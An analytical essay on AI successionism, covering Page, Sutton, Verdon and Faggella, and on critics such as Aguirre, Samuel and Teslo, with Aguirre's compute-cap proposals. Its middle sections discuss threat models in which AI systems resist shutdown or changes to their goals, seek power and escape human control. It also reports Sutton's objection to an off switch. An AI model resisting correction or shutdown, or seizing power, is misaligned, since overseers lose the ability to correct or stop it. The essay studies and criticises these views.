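# Humanist and Bioconservative Responses to AI Successionism since 2023

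## What do AI successionists claim, and who has answered them?

AI successionism is the view that it is inevitable, acceptable or desirable for artificial intelligence to take humanity's place. Its best-known advocates are Larry Page, the co-founder of Google; Richard Sutton, a computer scientist at the University of Alberta who received the Turing Award, his field's highest prize, in March 2025; Guillaume Verdon, a physicist who founded the effective accelerationism movement; and Daniel Faggella, an AI market researcher who runs a podcast and a series of meetings on what should come after humanity. The label "successionist" is recent, and some of the people it covers do not use it for themselves, but the idea is older. In *Life 3.0*, a popular book on the future of AI, Max Tegmark (2017) called it "digital utopianism" and credited the roboticist Hans Moravec's *Mind Children* (1988) with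 inspiring a generation of its followers.

Since 2023, a growing number of writers have argued against AI successionism, including a physicist, several philosophers, a pope and at least one former supporter. Their objections differ, partly because successionists make different claims.

### Three separate claims

In Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026), the journalist Sigal Samuel describes successionists as people who regard AI as "our rightful heir", think it wrong to restrain AI or even align it with human values, and would hand the world over to it even if that meant human extinction. Her description contains a prediction that AI will replace humanity, a value judgement that this would not be bad, and a call for people to help it happen.

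A person can hold any of these without the others. Ruxandra Teslo (2026), in *Handing over humanity*, quotes an employee of a large AI company who expects a superintelligence, an AI far beyond human ability, to rule over people permanently. "It's not my preferred outcome," he told her, but he could see no other. He accepts something close to the prediction and regrets it. Someone else might find replacement tolerable but do nothing to bring it about. The call to action is even in slight tension with the prediction, because if replacement is bound to come, helping can change only when it happens and what kind of AI takes over. Jan Kulveit, an AI researcher, observes in *The Memetics of AI Successionism* (2025) that successionist ideologies present replacement as some mixture of "desirable, heroic, or inevitable". The mixture matters because evidence that replacement is coming does not show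 that it is good.

Humanism here means the view that human lives and human flourishing have a worth that does not depend on any higher purpose. Samuel takes this view when she responds to talk of a more valuable species by asking "more valuable to whom?" and answering that "we're valuable to us". Bioconservatives want to keep human nature as it is rather than redesign it with technology. A bioconservative might edit a gene to cure an inherited disease, but would not edit one to make a healthy child cleverer.

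Transhumanists, by contrast, aim to carry human beings past their present biological limits. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, argued in 2017 that people should "merge" with machines, and according to The Nation's *The “Merge” With AI Has Already Begun*, he has signed up with the company Nectome to have his brain uploaded to a computer when he dies. If this worked, it would produce a posthuman, a being no longer human in the ordinary sense. An AI that people built from scratch would also be a posthuman, but transhumanists and successionists can disagree about such an AI because most transhumanists hope that some version of humanity will survive.

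Speciesism means giving a being more or less moral weight merely because of its species. Someone who cares about a dog's pain but not about the same pain in a pig, only because it is a pig, is a speciesist. Larry Page brought the word into the argument about AI when he called Elon Musk a speciesist.

### The quarrel between Page and Musk

On 18 July 2015, Musk and his then wife, Talulah Riley, gave a party in Napa Valley, California. The guests included Tegmark and Page, who was still running Google. At dinner, Page and Tegmark discussed whether machines would necessarily be conscious, a question Page thought was a red herring. Later, after cocktails, Page and Musk began to argue about the future of AI, and they continued into the early hours as more guests gathered to listen.

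Page's position, in Tegmark's paraphrase, was that digital life is "the natural and desirable next step in the cosmic evolution". If people let digital minds be free and did not try to stop or enslave them, the outcome was almost certain to be good. Life ought to spread through the Galaxy, Page thought, and it could do so only in digital form. He worried that fear of AI would delay all this, or that the military would take the technology over. Musk kept asking how he could be so confident that digital life would not destroy everything people care about. At times Page answered by calling him "specieist", which Tegmark explains as treating some life forms as inferior just because silicon, and not carbon, is what they are made of. (Strictly, that is a prejudice about materials. The charge has kept the name of the one about species.)

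Metz, Weise and colleagues (2023) give a second account in *Ego, fear and money*, a New York Times investigation based on interviews with more than 80 people, two of whom had been at the party. In their account, Page expected humans to merge with intelligent machines, after which many kinds of intelligence would compete for resources and the best would win. Musk replied that the machines would then destroy humanity. He later called the insult "the last straw".

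Musk testified in April 2026, at the trial of his lawsuit against OpenAI, that the company exists because Page called him a specieist (Fortune, 2026). Axios' *Musk casts himself as AI's good guy in testimony vs. OpenAI* (2026) described the story as "oft-told". This time Musk added that he had asked Page what would happen if AI wiped out all humans, and that Page said this would be "fine so long as artificial intelligence survives" (Emirates 24/7, *Key takeaways from Musk's testimony at OpenAI trial*).

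That sentence would make Page an especially blunt successionist, but it rests on the word of Musk, who was recalling a conversation almost eleven years old. Musk was also a litigant, and it helped his case to say that he founded OpenAI out of concern for humanity. None of these accounts comes from Page, and they differ. Tegmark, who was there, describes Page as sure that things would turn out well, rather than as someone who would not mind if everyone died.

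Accounts differ even on the date of the argument. Walter Isaacson's biography of Musk places it at a birthday party in 2013, and *The control key* (2023), a Time magazine piece drawn from the book, and Fortune (2023) repeat this. Tegmark's exact date and the Times's reporting favour 2015. But Musk had been raising the dangers of AI with Page for years, often late at night when he stayed at Page's house, so Isaacson may be describing an earlier argument in the same dispute.

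Musk's own position has since become less clear. On 5 October 2026 he wrote on X that spreading superintelligence to the stars is "a great success condition for a biological bootloader". A bootloader is the small program that starts a computer and then gives way to the main system. Émile Torres (2026) collects reactions to the post in *Would the Singularity Foment War?*, including that of the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, who took it to mean that Musk "is ready to replace humans with machines". In the one-line post, Musk did not say whether humans would still exist. In an undated interview reported by the Russian newspaper Argumenty i Fakty in *Тайное общество* ("Secret Society"), he attacked what he called the "extinctionist mindset" and said that a universe with humanity in it is more interesting than one without.

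### What Sutton, Verdon and Faggella have said

Page plainly made the value judgement in 2015, as the word "desirable" shows. His call to action was mild, since it amounted to leaving digital minds alone. The word "natural" brought him close to the prediction, but he worried about delay, so he did not think the timetable was fixed.

Sutton had defended a similar view six months earlier, in January 2015, at a meeting of AI researchers in Puerto Rico. The host was the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that Tegmark, the physicist Anthony Aguirre and three others had founded the year before. Tegmark calls Sutton's speech "a passionate defense of digital utopianism" but gives no further details, and the organisers had banned the press. But the meeting as a whole produced an open letter, eventually signed by over eight thousand people, that asked researchers to aim for intelligence that is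 beneficial and not merely powerful.

In 2023 Sutton recorded a talk called *AI Succession* for the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai. He argued in four steps that the passage from humanity to AI is inevitable and that people should prepare for it without fear. At about this time the author David A. Price came across a post in which Sutton asked why an AI that became smarter than people shouldn't become more powerful than them if it could. Price later interviewed Sutton for an October 2025 essay in the Wall Street Journal, which Slashdot's *AI's 'Cheerful Apocalyptics'* quotes at length.

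Sutton told Price that AIs are more like children than like other inventions. He said nobody would want a button to switch off a child who did the wrong thing, yet people assume they must have one for AI. Price asked whether Sutton would be at peace with AIs that decided to wipe out humanity. Sutton said that he saw nothing "sacred about human DNA", that most species go extinct eventually, and that if people really were "holding the universe back from being the best universe that it could", it would be OK for them to go.

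Sutton made the prediction without reservation in 2023 and the value judgement with a condition in 2025. The condition presupposes that a universe can be better or worse apart from how it is for the people in it, and it leaves open who would decide that humanity had become an obstacle. He mainly asks people to give up the wish for control. If the episode title "Humanity Never Had Control in the First Place" is a fair guide, he went further on Faggella's podcast.

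Verdon, who posts on X as Based Beff Jezos, emphasises the call to action most. Effective accelerationism, or e/acc, dates from 2022, and its supporters want AI developed as fast as possible. Verdon argues from physics that the universe tends towards ever more intelligent systems, and he has called e/acc a "meta-religion" that is about "having faith" in this tendency. In the movement's founding notes he wrote that it "has no particular allegiance to the biological substrate", meaning that it does not matter whether intelligence runs on cells or on chips. This is indifference to replacement more than enthusiasm for it, but it is enough for the value judgement because it implies that losing the biological substrate would not be a loss.

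Samuel's article in Vox lists prominent sympathisers. The investor Marc Andreessen named e/acc thinkers among his "patron saints". Garry Tan, who heads the start-up accelerator Y Combinator, put "e/acc" in his social media profile and invested in Verdon's computer company. Altman told Verdon on X that "you cannot outaccelerate me". These examples are good evidence that powerful people favour speed, but they give little reason to think those people would accept the end of humanity. Altman wrote on 1 May 2026 that OpenAI wants to build tools for people and "not entities to replace them".

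Faggella comes closest to making all three claims together. He coined the term "worthy successor" for an AI so capable and so morally valuable that humanity should want it to determine the future. The page for his podcast, *The Trajectory*, predicts that AGI (AI that matches humans across most intellectual tasks) and the merger of people with machines "are going to radically expand the process of life beyond humanity". It gives the podcast's subject as how people should "define and create" the successor, which goes well beyond standing aside. On the value judgement, Landymore's *Top AI Industry Figures Secretly Hoping AI Will Wipe Out Humankind* quotes him telling Price in 2025 that the seat of all moral value until the end of the universe "will not be f*cking opposable thumbs". But Faggella has criteria for worthiness, and an AI that failed them would have no claim on the future.

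### The Worthy Successor symposium

In September 2025, Faggella held an invitation-only symposium at the New York Academy of Sciences. Samuel attended on the condition that she name only the keynote speakers, and her article is the fullest description of a gathering of successionists. She writes that the attendees included employees of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI, as well as people from think tanks that shape US government policy on AI.

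Faggella told his audience that trying to preserve the human species as it is would be silly. He said they could either tie their moral hopes "eternally to 23 chromosomes" or ask "the cosmic questions". He then argued, roughly, that perhaps nothing in the universe is rarer or more valuable than consciousness, the capacity to have experiences and to matter morally. He likens it to a flame, and humanity to the torch that carries it for now. If an AI could carry it much further, and have kinds of bliss and moral value that people cannot imagine, he sees no reason why people should not let it. The audience applauded loudly.

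Faggella's argument differs from Page's, at least on consciousness. Page dismissed the question at dinner in 2015, but for Faggella consciousness is the whole reason to want a successor. On his premises, an unconscious AI that spread across the Galaxy would have put out the flame.

One speaker, former member of Congress Brad Carson, dissented. He said that he wanted AI "to be a tool that allows human flourishing" and that a future in which AI is only a tool is still possible. Faggella called Carson a brave man for entering the room, and said it was probably the only one in the country where most people would disagree with him.

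Afterwards a couple of dozen attendees went for drinks on a hotel balcony, where Samuel found that they disagreed with one another. A biologist was eager to merge humans with AI. He would ask the AI to work out how, then "take it off the leash" and let it direct its own evolution and ours. He accepted that only a select group of people would make it through. A researcher from one of the major AI companies did not insist on a merger. He said humans need not survive, because AIs learn from human writing and the human spirit would live on in them: "So on the cosmic level, I'm okay with it."

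Samuel concludes that successionism is "not a fringe view" and that it is becoming highly influential. Her evidence supports the claim about influence better than the claim that the view isn't fringe. She doesn't say how many guests agreed with Faggella, at least one (Carson) did not, and Faggella himself concedes in a joke that the rest of the country is on Carson's side. Jaron Lanier, a computer scientist at Microsoft who is critical of the idea, told Price that AI researchers often talk this way at dinners and parties, and that he had heard people at conferences complain that having children makes a person too committed to the human species. He still thought the number of believers was small, but he worried that they "happen to be positioned in stations of great influence".

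### The critics

The main replies, in order of date, are these.

- Late 2023: Anthony Aguirre publishes *Close the Gates*, an argument against building AI that surpasses humans in general. In *Keep the Future Human* (2025) he adds an alternative, Tool AI: powerful systems that people direct and that do not act as independent agents.
- January 2024: the blogger Scott Alexander asks in *Should The Future Be Human?* what an AI would have to be like before he could accept it as humanity's successor.
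- May 2024: the philosopher Shannon Vallor (2024), in *The Danger Of Superhuman AI Is Not What You Think*, argues that talk of "superhuman" machines erases what is most important about being human.
- September 2025: Paul Kingsnorth, an English writer and Orthodox Christian, publishes *Against the Machine*, on technology as the unmaking of humanity.
- October 2025: Kulveit explains the spread of successionism by the relief it offers. The risks of AI are painful to think about, and a doctrine that turns catastrophe into destiny takes the pain away.
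- By May 2026: Pope Leo XIV writes in his encyclical *Magnifica Humanitas* of a "pressing duty to remain profoundly human".
- 28 May 2026: Samuel publishes her account of the symposium and calls for a new humanism.
- 6 October 2026: Émile Torres (2026), in *“AI Successionism” Is Dangerously Misleading*, objects that the label hides other people in Silicon Valley who also want posthumans to supplant our species.
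- 11 November 2026: Teslo argues that even hopeful pictures of life after AGI leave little room for human self-determination.
- 14 November 2026: David Shapiro (2026), in *AI is not your tool or slave. It is your successor*, sets out the case for replacement as someone who "used to believe this", grants that it is compelling, and rejects it.

These critics fear different losses, and a successionist who had satisfied one of them might have nothing to say to another.

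Torres is concerned with the loss of human lives. Torres reasons that once posthumans ran the world, ordinary people would serve no purpose in it and would use up resources that the posthumans could put to other ends, so our species would soon die out despite any earlier promises. Samuel seems to share this concern, given her remark about humans being valuable to themselves. A credible assurance that people would survive, if anyone could give one, would address much of this group's concern.

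It would do little to address the concerns of Aguirre, Carson or Teslo, which are about control. In the future that an acquaintance described to Teslo, no one would have to die, and people might be healthy and rich under the care of a benevolent machine, but they would no longer decide anything that mattered. Her complaint therefore applies not only to successionists but also to the many AI builders who would be horrified by human extinction.

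Leo XIV and Kingsnorth fear for human nature, and their worry would remain even if people kept their lives and votes but redesigned themselves into something else. Vallor has a similar concern. She thinks the damage begins with the way people talk, before any superhuman machine exists, because people who measure themselves against such a machine already think less of what they are. But she does not want to keep the species as it is, and Samuel quotes her dismissing an older humanism, which looks for fixed traits that make humans unique, as "the naive version".

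Alexander fits none of these groups. He would mourn the loss of consciousness, individuality, art and curiosity, whoever has them, and he writes that he would be more willing to accept AIs as successors if they were clearly many distinct individuals and not one hive mind. He therefore objects to bad successors more than to succession itself. In October 2026, Torres put him among the people who want humanity to give way.

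## Can humanity decline to build its successor?

These objections can guide action only if people still have some say in whether AI replaces them. Richard Sutton argued on Dwarkesh Patel's podcast in 2025 that succession is inevitable, using four steps similar to those in his 2023 talk. Anthony Aguirre, who runs the Future of Life Institute, thinks people can still refuse and has worked out in some detail what refusing would involve.

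### Sutton's four steps

Sutton's argument runs as follows.

1. No government or organisation dominates the world or gives humanity a single point of view, and people do not agree on how the world should be run.
2. Researchers will eventually work out how intelligence works.
3. They will not stop at human-level intelligence but will go on to reach superintelligence.
4. Over time, the most intelligent things around will gain resources and power.

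Sutton says these four steps together make succession to AI, or to "AI-enabled, augmented humans", more or less inevitable. The first step describes the world as it is, and the other three are forecasts. None is a value judgement, and Sutton himself says the outcome could be good or bad. Patel accepted all four steps and the conclusion, then spent the rest of the conversation questioning how Sutton felt about it.

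Even if every step of the argument is right, it does not show that humanity will disappear. The conclusion includes augmented humans, so a world run by people with AI implants would fulfill the forecast, and many transhumanists would be happy with such a world.

Sutton makes his value judgement afterwards, when he encourages people "to think positively about it". He gives two reasons. The first is that people have tried for thousands of years to understand their own minds, and creating intelligence would mean they had succeeded. The second concerns AI's place in the history of the universe. Plants, animals and people are replicators, which can copy themselves without understanding how the copies work, as parents do when they have a child. AIs are designed, so their makers can understand and change them, and in time AIs will design other AIs. Sutton counts this as one of the four great stages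 of the universe, after those that produced stars, planets and life, and thinks people should be proud of their part in it.

### Why Aguirre expects replacement

Aguirre (2025), in *Keep the Future Human*, treats the letters of AGI as standing for autonomy (the ability to act without supervision), generality (breadth) and intelligence (competence at mental tasks). Plenty of software has one or two of these. AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, outperforms any person at its task but can do nothing else. A self-driving car is autonomous but narrow. GPT-4 was general, but Aguirre rates it as weak in the other two. When he wrote, in March 2025, only humans combined all three at a high level, which he thinks is why employers could not simply replace a person with a program.

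He wants to prevent systems that combine all three at or above the level of the best human experts. No person is that capable, since nobody is a leading chemist, lawyer and general at once. Such a system would also have advantages besides cleverness. It would not get tired, and its owners could copy it along with everything it had learned and make it faster by adding chips.

Aguirre predicts that these systems would replace people through a chain of causes that begins with companies' financial incentives. Companies pay modest sums for software that helps their staff but would pay far more for software that does the staff's work, and wages make up a substantial part of a world economy of roughly $100 trillion a year. OpenAI defines AGI as a highly autonomous system that "outperforms humans at most economically valuable work".

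Competition could also push people to delegate their decisions to AI. Suppose a chief executive's competitors all use AGI advisers that make faster and better decisions than any person. She has to get one too. Its advice is consistently good, but she understands less and less of the reasoning behind it, until her job consists of approving what it proposes. A military commander whose enemy has automated command systems is under the same pressure. In both cases, people hand over power to keep up with their rivals, without anyone seizing it.

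Some systems might also take power for themselves. Aguirre compares them to corporations, which set out to make a profit and end up lobbying politicians and hiding evidence of harm, because influence and secrecy help with almost any goal. Finally, an AGI better than people at AI research could design its own successor, and nothing about human-level ability would make the process stop there. He says people could no more control the superintelligence at the end of this process than a fern could control General Motors, even if the company's bylaws required it to do what the fern wanted.

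Aguirre uses "replacement" to mean that people would lose first their work and then their role in deciding where civilisation goes. They might also die out, but his argument does not depend on that. He grants that a world full of powerful, uncontrolled AIs might be a good one for humans to live in, but he objects that "it wouldn't be our world".

He says very little to people who would welcome this. In a footnote, he suggests that those who look forward to a technological "singularity" should remember that singularities in physics crush whatever falls in. This pun gives a successionist no reason to change their mind. Elsewhere he says that overwhelming majorities of the public do not want smarter-than-human AI, but that is an argument about who should decide and leaves open whether the majority is right.

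### "Control Inversion"

Much of this depends on the claim that nobody could control a superintelligence, which Aguirre defended later in 2025 in a separate paper, *Control Inversion*. He defines meaningful control over a system as people's ability to understand it, change its goals, set bounds on its behaviour, override its decisions and shut it down in an emergency. Control differs from alignment because an AI that wants what is good for people may still not do what they tell it to.

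He then offers three arguments that control in this sense is out of reach:

- A system with goals has a reason to stop people from changing those goals or switching it off, since either would prevent it from achieving them. Control is therefore a contest, and people would be up against an opponent that is faster and better at strategy.
- Even a perfectly aligned system would be too fast and too complex for people to direct. Aguirre imagines a chief executive who experiences time at one-fiftieth of the speed of her company. While she sits through a one-hour meeting, fifty hours pass for her staff, which is more than a full working week. They can be entirely loyal to her and still have to choose between waiting for her and deciding without her.
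- The people building AI are racing one another, under economic pressure to delegate, and systems may spread beyond anyone's reach. So developers are unlikely to use even the safeguards that would work.

He adds that the step from AGI to superintelligence would probably be quick, leaving little time to invent better methods. He argues that as AI becomes more capable and autonomous, it stops being a tool that gives its owners power and begins to absorb their power. A race to superintelligence would "merely determine who introduces an uncontrollable power into the world". He allows one possible exception, a system that engineers build slowly and whose safety properties they prove mathematically, but he thinks this would require an almost complete reversal of how companies work now.

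The argument from speed shows at most that people could not control a much faster AI in detail. They might still be able to shut it down. In *Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre supports the argument with Ashby's law, a principle from control theory that says, roughly, that a controller must be able to vary in as many ways as the thing it controls. This is a condition for detailed control, but a technician who cannot follow a single calculation in a data centre can still cut its power. Similarly, the slow chief executive can no longer manage her company, but she can still close it if her staff are loyal. To show that she would lose this ability too, Aguirre needs his first argument, in which the system resists. That argument applies only to systems whose goals conflict with being switched off. Aguirre expects companies to build such systems, but other kinds are possible.

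Aguirre's definition of control is also demanding. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) proposes a looser one, based chiefly on how well people can do the things they want, such as eating, having shelter and enjoying their lives. By that measure, people under the care of a benevolent machine might have plenty of control. But the definition also covers setting goals, and the executive who approves whatever her adviser suggests no longer sets many of her own, so Aguirre's worry still applies, at least in part.

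### What both men take for granted

"Control Inversion" is close to being a long defence of Sutton's fourth step. Sutton expects the most intelligent things around to end up with the power, and so does Aguirre. Neither thinks that superintelligence would remain a servant. In both men's writing and talk, even the same extinct relatives turn up. Sutton wonders aloud whether humans might be like Neanderthals giving rise to *Homo sapiens*, while Aguirre's closing chapter, *The choice before us*, notes that the Neanderthals died out, partly because of us. (Aguirre has the better of this one. Neanderthals were mostly our cousins rather than our ancestors.)

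They could both be wrong. The cleverest people are seldom the most powerful, and voters, armies and inherited money also matter. In *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, Bales mostly assumes that AI systems will seek and acquire a great deal of power, and asks whether this would disempower humans. Sutton could fairly be asked the same question, because AIs could grow rich by producing new wealth while people kept what they had. *What would power seeking misaligned AGI actually do* argues from evolutionary biology and game theory that even an AGI whose goals differed from ours would more likely cooperate with people or avoid them than subjugate them. But it draws on patterns among agents that have power over each other, and people would have nothing to bargain with if Aguirre's fern is the right comparison.

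Institutions might also slow a superintelligence down. *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* (2026) argues that a superintelligence would begin with no more knowledge than its contemporaries and could learn new facts about the physical world only as fast as experiments run. Compulsory waiting periods for access to critical infrastructure would hamper it more than a slower agent, which has more wasted time to absorb the delay. The paper concedes that waiting periods would fail if an AI got around the rules and acted immediately, before anyone could respond.

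It could also fail in a more ordinary way, because waiting periods cost money and an organisation that drops them gets ahead of one that keeps them. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) similarly argues that AIs that do not prioritise accumulating power are likely to lose influence to those that do. This is the best support for the fourth step, because it does not require any particular AI to be greedy. But it assumes that several superintelligences already exist and compete, which Aguirre proposes to prevent.

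### Can anyone stop it?

The disagreement is therefore about the first three steps. Aguirre calls the idea that AGI and superintelligence are inevitable "a choice masquerading as fate", and says such stories keep people from seeing the alternatives.

No successionist appears to have answered him directly, so this exchange is a reconstruction. Sutton comes closest with the first step of his argument, that nobody speaks for humanity. If that is true, nobody can refuse on humanity's behalf, and whatever one country gives up, another will build. Aguirre describes the same problem. As long as one competitor is committed to racing, the others feel they have to keep going.

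People can agree on a single prohibition without agreeing on how the world should be run. The United States and the Soviet Union disagreed about almost everything but still agreed to reduce their nuclear arsenals. In Aguirre's account, they did so once they understood that the smoke from a nuclear war would ruin even a country that struck first and was never hit back.

"Control Inversion" matters to the politics because a ban on superintelligence needs much less trust to hold if rival governments believe that nobody will command it. Cheating would then win them nothing, whereas if each believed that whoever built it first would command it, each would gain by cheating and expect the other to cheat. But both would have to be nearly certain that nobody could stay in control. A government that saw even a one-in-five chance of doing so, and suspected its rival of thinking the same, might take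 the gamble itself rather than leave it to the rival.

Historical precedent only partly supports Aguirre. He notes that armies have not bred cloned or genetically engineered soldiers, although they probably could. He also admits that the record of preventing great powers from getting a technology they badly want "isn't great". The nuclear example is weaker still because the two countries limited their weapons only after building them and seeing them used, whereas he needs governments to stop beforehand. Companies also had no prospect of earning trillions of dollars from cloned soldiers or warheads, as they might from AI.

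A different problem with Sutton's second and third steps is that they have no dates. Sutton says researchers will work out intelligence "eventually". If this means within the next thousand years, Aguirre hardly needs to deny it. He leaves open that people may one day build an AGI they can control, or even decide that machines would run the world better, provided that they understand what they are doing and that humanity as a whole has had a say. But he denies that they have to build one in the next few years, in a race. A fifty-year pause would be a victory for him without contradicting Sutton's forecast.

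### The limits Aguirre proposes

Aguirre's plan relies on the most powerful AI needing enormous amounts of computation. Software is easy to copy and carry across a border, but the specialised chips that perform this computation are scarce. One firm, ASML, makes the machines that etch them, and another, TSMC, manufactures the great majority of the chips. The standard measure of computation is the floating-point operation, or FLOP, a single addition or multiplication.

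He would first make companies report any system that took more than 10²⁵ FLOP to train or that runs faster than 10¹⁸ FLOP per second. About 100 of the newest Nvidia chips of early 2025, worth some $5 million, would reach that speed. He would then set hard caps of 10²⁷ FLOP in total and 10²⁰ FLOP per second. No system that existed when he wrote had reached the cap on total FLOP. He estimates that OpenAI's o3 needed about 10²⁰ FLOP per second to solve visual puzzles as quickly as a competent person, so the speed cap would hold similar reasoning systems to roughly human pace.

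Regulators could do much of the enforcement through the chips themselves. Many phones already contain a secret cryptographic key that lets the owner lock them remotely, and AI chips could carry a similar key. An inspector could confirm where a chip is by timing its replies, because no signal travels faster than light. A regulator could also license each chip for a fixed amount of computation, so that a model would stop working if nobody renewed the licence.

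The United States would first ask companies to halt any training run above the cap, and would register large runs within about a year. It would then negotiate with China and the other countries that make advanced chips to set up an agency like the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear facilities.

Caps alone would still allow some dangerous systems, so Aguirre adds liability. The makers of an AI that is highly autonomous, general and intelligent would have to pay for any harm it did, even if they had not been careless. The law already treats explosives this way. Everyone who helped produce the system would share the liability, and executives could be personally liable for gross negligence, with criminal penalties in the worst cases. A company could avoid this liability by showing that its system is weak, narrow, passive, small or demonstrably safe. He hopes that most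 companies would choose to build systems of that kind instead.

Regulation would come more slowly, in five tiers. A "safety case" here is a documented argument that a system is safe enough to use.

| Tier | Systems covered | Before training | Before release |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Weak in autonomy, generality and intelligence | Nothing | Nothing |
| 1 | Strong in one | Nothing | Possibly a safety case, depending on the use |
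| 2 | Strong in two | Registration | Approved safety case and independent audits |
| 3 | Strong in all three | Approval of a safety and security plan | Safety case that guarantees a limit on the risk, plus a permanent off switch |
| 4 | Above either computing cap | Banned until countries agree to lift the cap | Banned until countries agree to lift the cap |

Aguirre acknowledges that the caps would become less effective over time. He cites a study which found that the computation needed for a given level of performance in image recognition fell by a factor of 2.5 each year. If the same held for the most capable systems, a model that takes 10²⁷ FLOP now would take about 10²⁶ in two and a half years and 10²⁵ in five. The agency could lower the cap, but chips also get cheaper, and a lower cap would eventually cover hardware that ordinary businesses own. The plan might therefore work for several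 years, perhaps a decade. That is enough time for research and negotiation, but a delay does not refute a forecast that humanity will eventually build its successor.

### The Tool AI alternative

Aguirre does not want people to give up AI. He thinks that Tool AI, systems that lack at least one of the three properties or that people can reliably control, could deliver almost everything that AGI promises. AlphaFold took about a hundred-thousandth of the computation that went into GPT-4. He points out that medicine already has millions of researchers, who could do more with better instruments. Several limited systems could also work together on a large task while people oversaw the connections between them. He thinks the makers of a tool that acts on its own should be able to quantify the chance that it will exceed its limits and justify the figure, as aircraft engineers do.

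Tools can be dangerous too. He compares them to a chainsaw, and AGI to a pet tiger. He answers "a clear...maybe" to his own question of whether society could manage powerful tools, since they would still put people out of work and help criminals and propagandists.

In a later series of essays, *A Better Path for AI*, he extends the case to products that compete for people's attention and attachment. The Future of Life Institute podcast describes these products as part of the same race to replace people. Brad Carson, the dissenter at Faggella's symposium, is among those who endorse *Keep the Future Human* on the essay's website.

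Aguirre concedes that pushing hard on any one of the three properties tends to raise the others, and that it may be hard to build a very general and capable system that nobody could easily turn into an independent agent. A model that writes excellent plans on request needs only a simple program around it to carry them out. Companies also have a strong incentive to write that program because, by Aguirre's own account, the profit is in replacing workers. Regulation would therefore be needed to keep AI systems as tools, which makes Tool AI less of a technical alternative to regulation.

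Choosing tools would also delay cures for some diseases. Aguirre calls this "a real cost" but thinks waiting is better, because a catastrophe, unlike a delay, would be permanent, and almost everyone would still enjoy the benefits when they came. People who die in the meantime would miss those benefits. This objection matters to anyone who hopes that AI will save their own life or their parents'. It should matter much less to a successionist who cares about the next billion years of the universe, since a few decades spent on choosing a better successor would make almost no difference on that scale.

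### Is there the political will?

Aguirre says the main thing missing is political and social will, which he expects to come from either a great deal of campaigning or a serious disaster. He gives some discouraging examples in his footnotes. Most AI companies opposed SB 1047, a fairly mild California bill, in public or in private. The European Union took about three and a half years to bring its AI Act into force, and the US government rescinded an executive order that had required companies to report their largest training runs.

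The will to decline seems stronger outside the companies. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a Statement on Superintelligence, which calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that it can be done safely and controllably, and strong public support. The signatories included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most cited researchers in AI; Steve Bannon, Donald Trump's former strategist; Susan Rice, Barack Obama's former national security adviser; Mike Mullen, a former chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff; Paolo Benanti, a friar who has advised the Vatican on AI; and the Duke and Duchess of Sussex. Few other political demands could have united these people. But signing requires little of them, and the statement does not specify who would enforce the ban or at what level of computation it would begin.

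The institute also released a survey of 2,000 American adults. About 64 per cent said that superhuman AI should never be developed or should not be developed until it is proven safe and controllable, while about 5 per cent supported fast development without regulation. The institute was campaigning for a ban when it published the survey, which is a reason for caution. The larger figure also combines people who want to wait for proof of safety with people who want a permanent ban, and the two groups would disagree if that proof arrived. The survey also doesn't show that anyone would change their vote over the issue. Still, if enthusiasm were broad, only a very slanted questionnaire would have produced a figure of 5 per cent.

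The mood inside the laboratories seems to be different. Teslo had been in San Francisco for three weeks when she published her essay in November 2026. The resigned employee she quotes said matter-of-factly that superintelligence is something "we cannot stop at this point". He most feared that everyone might die, and he thought permanent rule by an AI would be much better than that. Teslo found that many people shared his view, and that "handover", in which humanity survives but entrusts its future to an AI, is considered one of the better outcomes. She overheard people say that it would be acceptable for humans to disappear if something better took their place, but she does not think this successionist position is common.

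These are a newcomer's anecdotes, but they suggest that many more people in the industry believe the forecast than share Sutton's cheerfulness about it. They also help explain what Aguirre means by a choice that looks like fate. The employee may be right about himself, because if he resigned, his company would hire someone else and superintelligence would arrive on much the same day. The same is true of each of his colleagues, but it does not follow that they could not prevent it together, since the work would stop if they all stopped. Sutton would answer, with the first step of his argument, that there is no collective "we" that could decide to stop, which is what a treaty with inspectors and caps on computation attempts to create.

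### From "inevitable" to "welcome"

Even if Sutton is right that nobody can stop AI succession, that would not give people a reason to be pleased about it. Death is also inevitable, and most people want to delay it.

Patel said that future generations will be human, but if we knew they would be Nazis we would not be comfortable handing them power, so calling AIs our offspring does not settle whether we should hand power to them. Sutton replied that most people have very little influence over what happens anyway, and that people's attitudes to change depend on how good they think the present is. He thinks it is "pretty bad". Patel answered that a Russian in the 1900s could have been tired of the tsar and still have wanted to know what kind of revolution it was before joining. Dissatisfaction is a reason to look for something better, but it does not show that a particular replacement is better.

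Sutton's case for pride in design also has a factual problem. He values designed minds because their makers understand how they work. Aguirre describes current AI systems as grown rather than designed, and says that reading their billions of internal numbers tells us little more than looking inside a brain would. If that remains true of the systems that take over, people will have produced something powerful without understanding it, as Sutton says parents have always done.

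His best argument for letting go is about fairness. He says it is "kind of aggressive" to insist that the whole future unfold as one would like, because other people want different things, which leads to conflict. He would prefer people to look after their own families and local goals. But this argument counts at least as much against the builders, because a company that creates a superintelligence settles the future for everybody, including people whose local goals include keeping their jobs and their governments.

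Aguirre's position also has a gap. He would let humanity hand over power after a full and informed discussion, so he has no objection to succession itself. If most people came to agree with Sutton, Aguirre would have to find an objection or accept succession, but most currently do not agree. Towards the end of the interview, Sutton said that change should be voluntary "rather than imposed on people", and called this a very important point. A superintelligence built in the next few years, against the wishes of most of those it would affect, would not meet that condition.

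## Is it a prejudice to prefer humans to AI?

Aguirre and Carson assume that people are entitled to prefer a human future to one that belongs to machines. Larry Page denied this when he called Elon Musk a specieist. If Page was right, large majority opposition to succession would deserve no more respect than large majority support for racial segregation.

### The charge of speciesism

The accusation of prejudice comes from arguments about animals. Peter Singer, a utilitarian philosopher, popularized the word "speciesism" in his 1975 book *Animal Liberation*, and dictionaries began listing it in the 1980s, according to *Science and Speciesism*. He compared bias towards one's own species with racism and sexism. Successionists make the same comparison on behalf of machines, usually in a remark or two.

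1. Belonging to a species is a biological fact, like belonging to a race, and does not by itself make anyone matter more.
2. What makes a being matter is something else, such as consciousness, reason or the ability to suffer and be happy.
3. An AI could have whatever this is, perhaps to a greater degree than people do.
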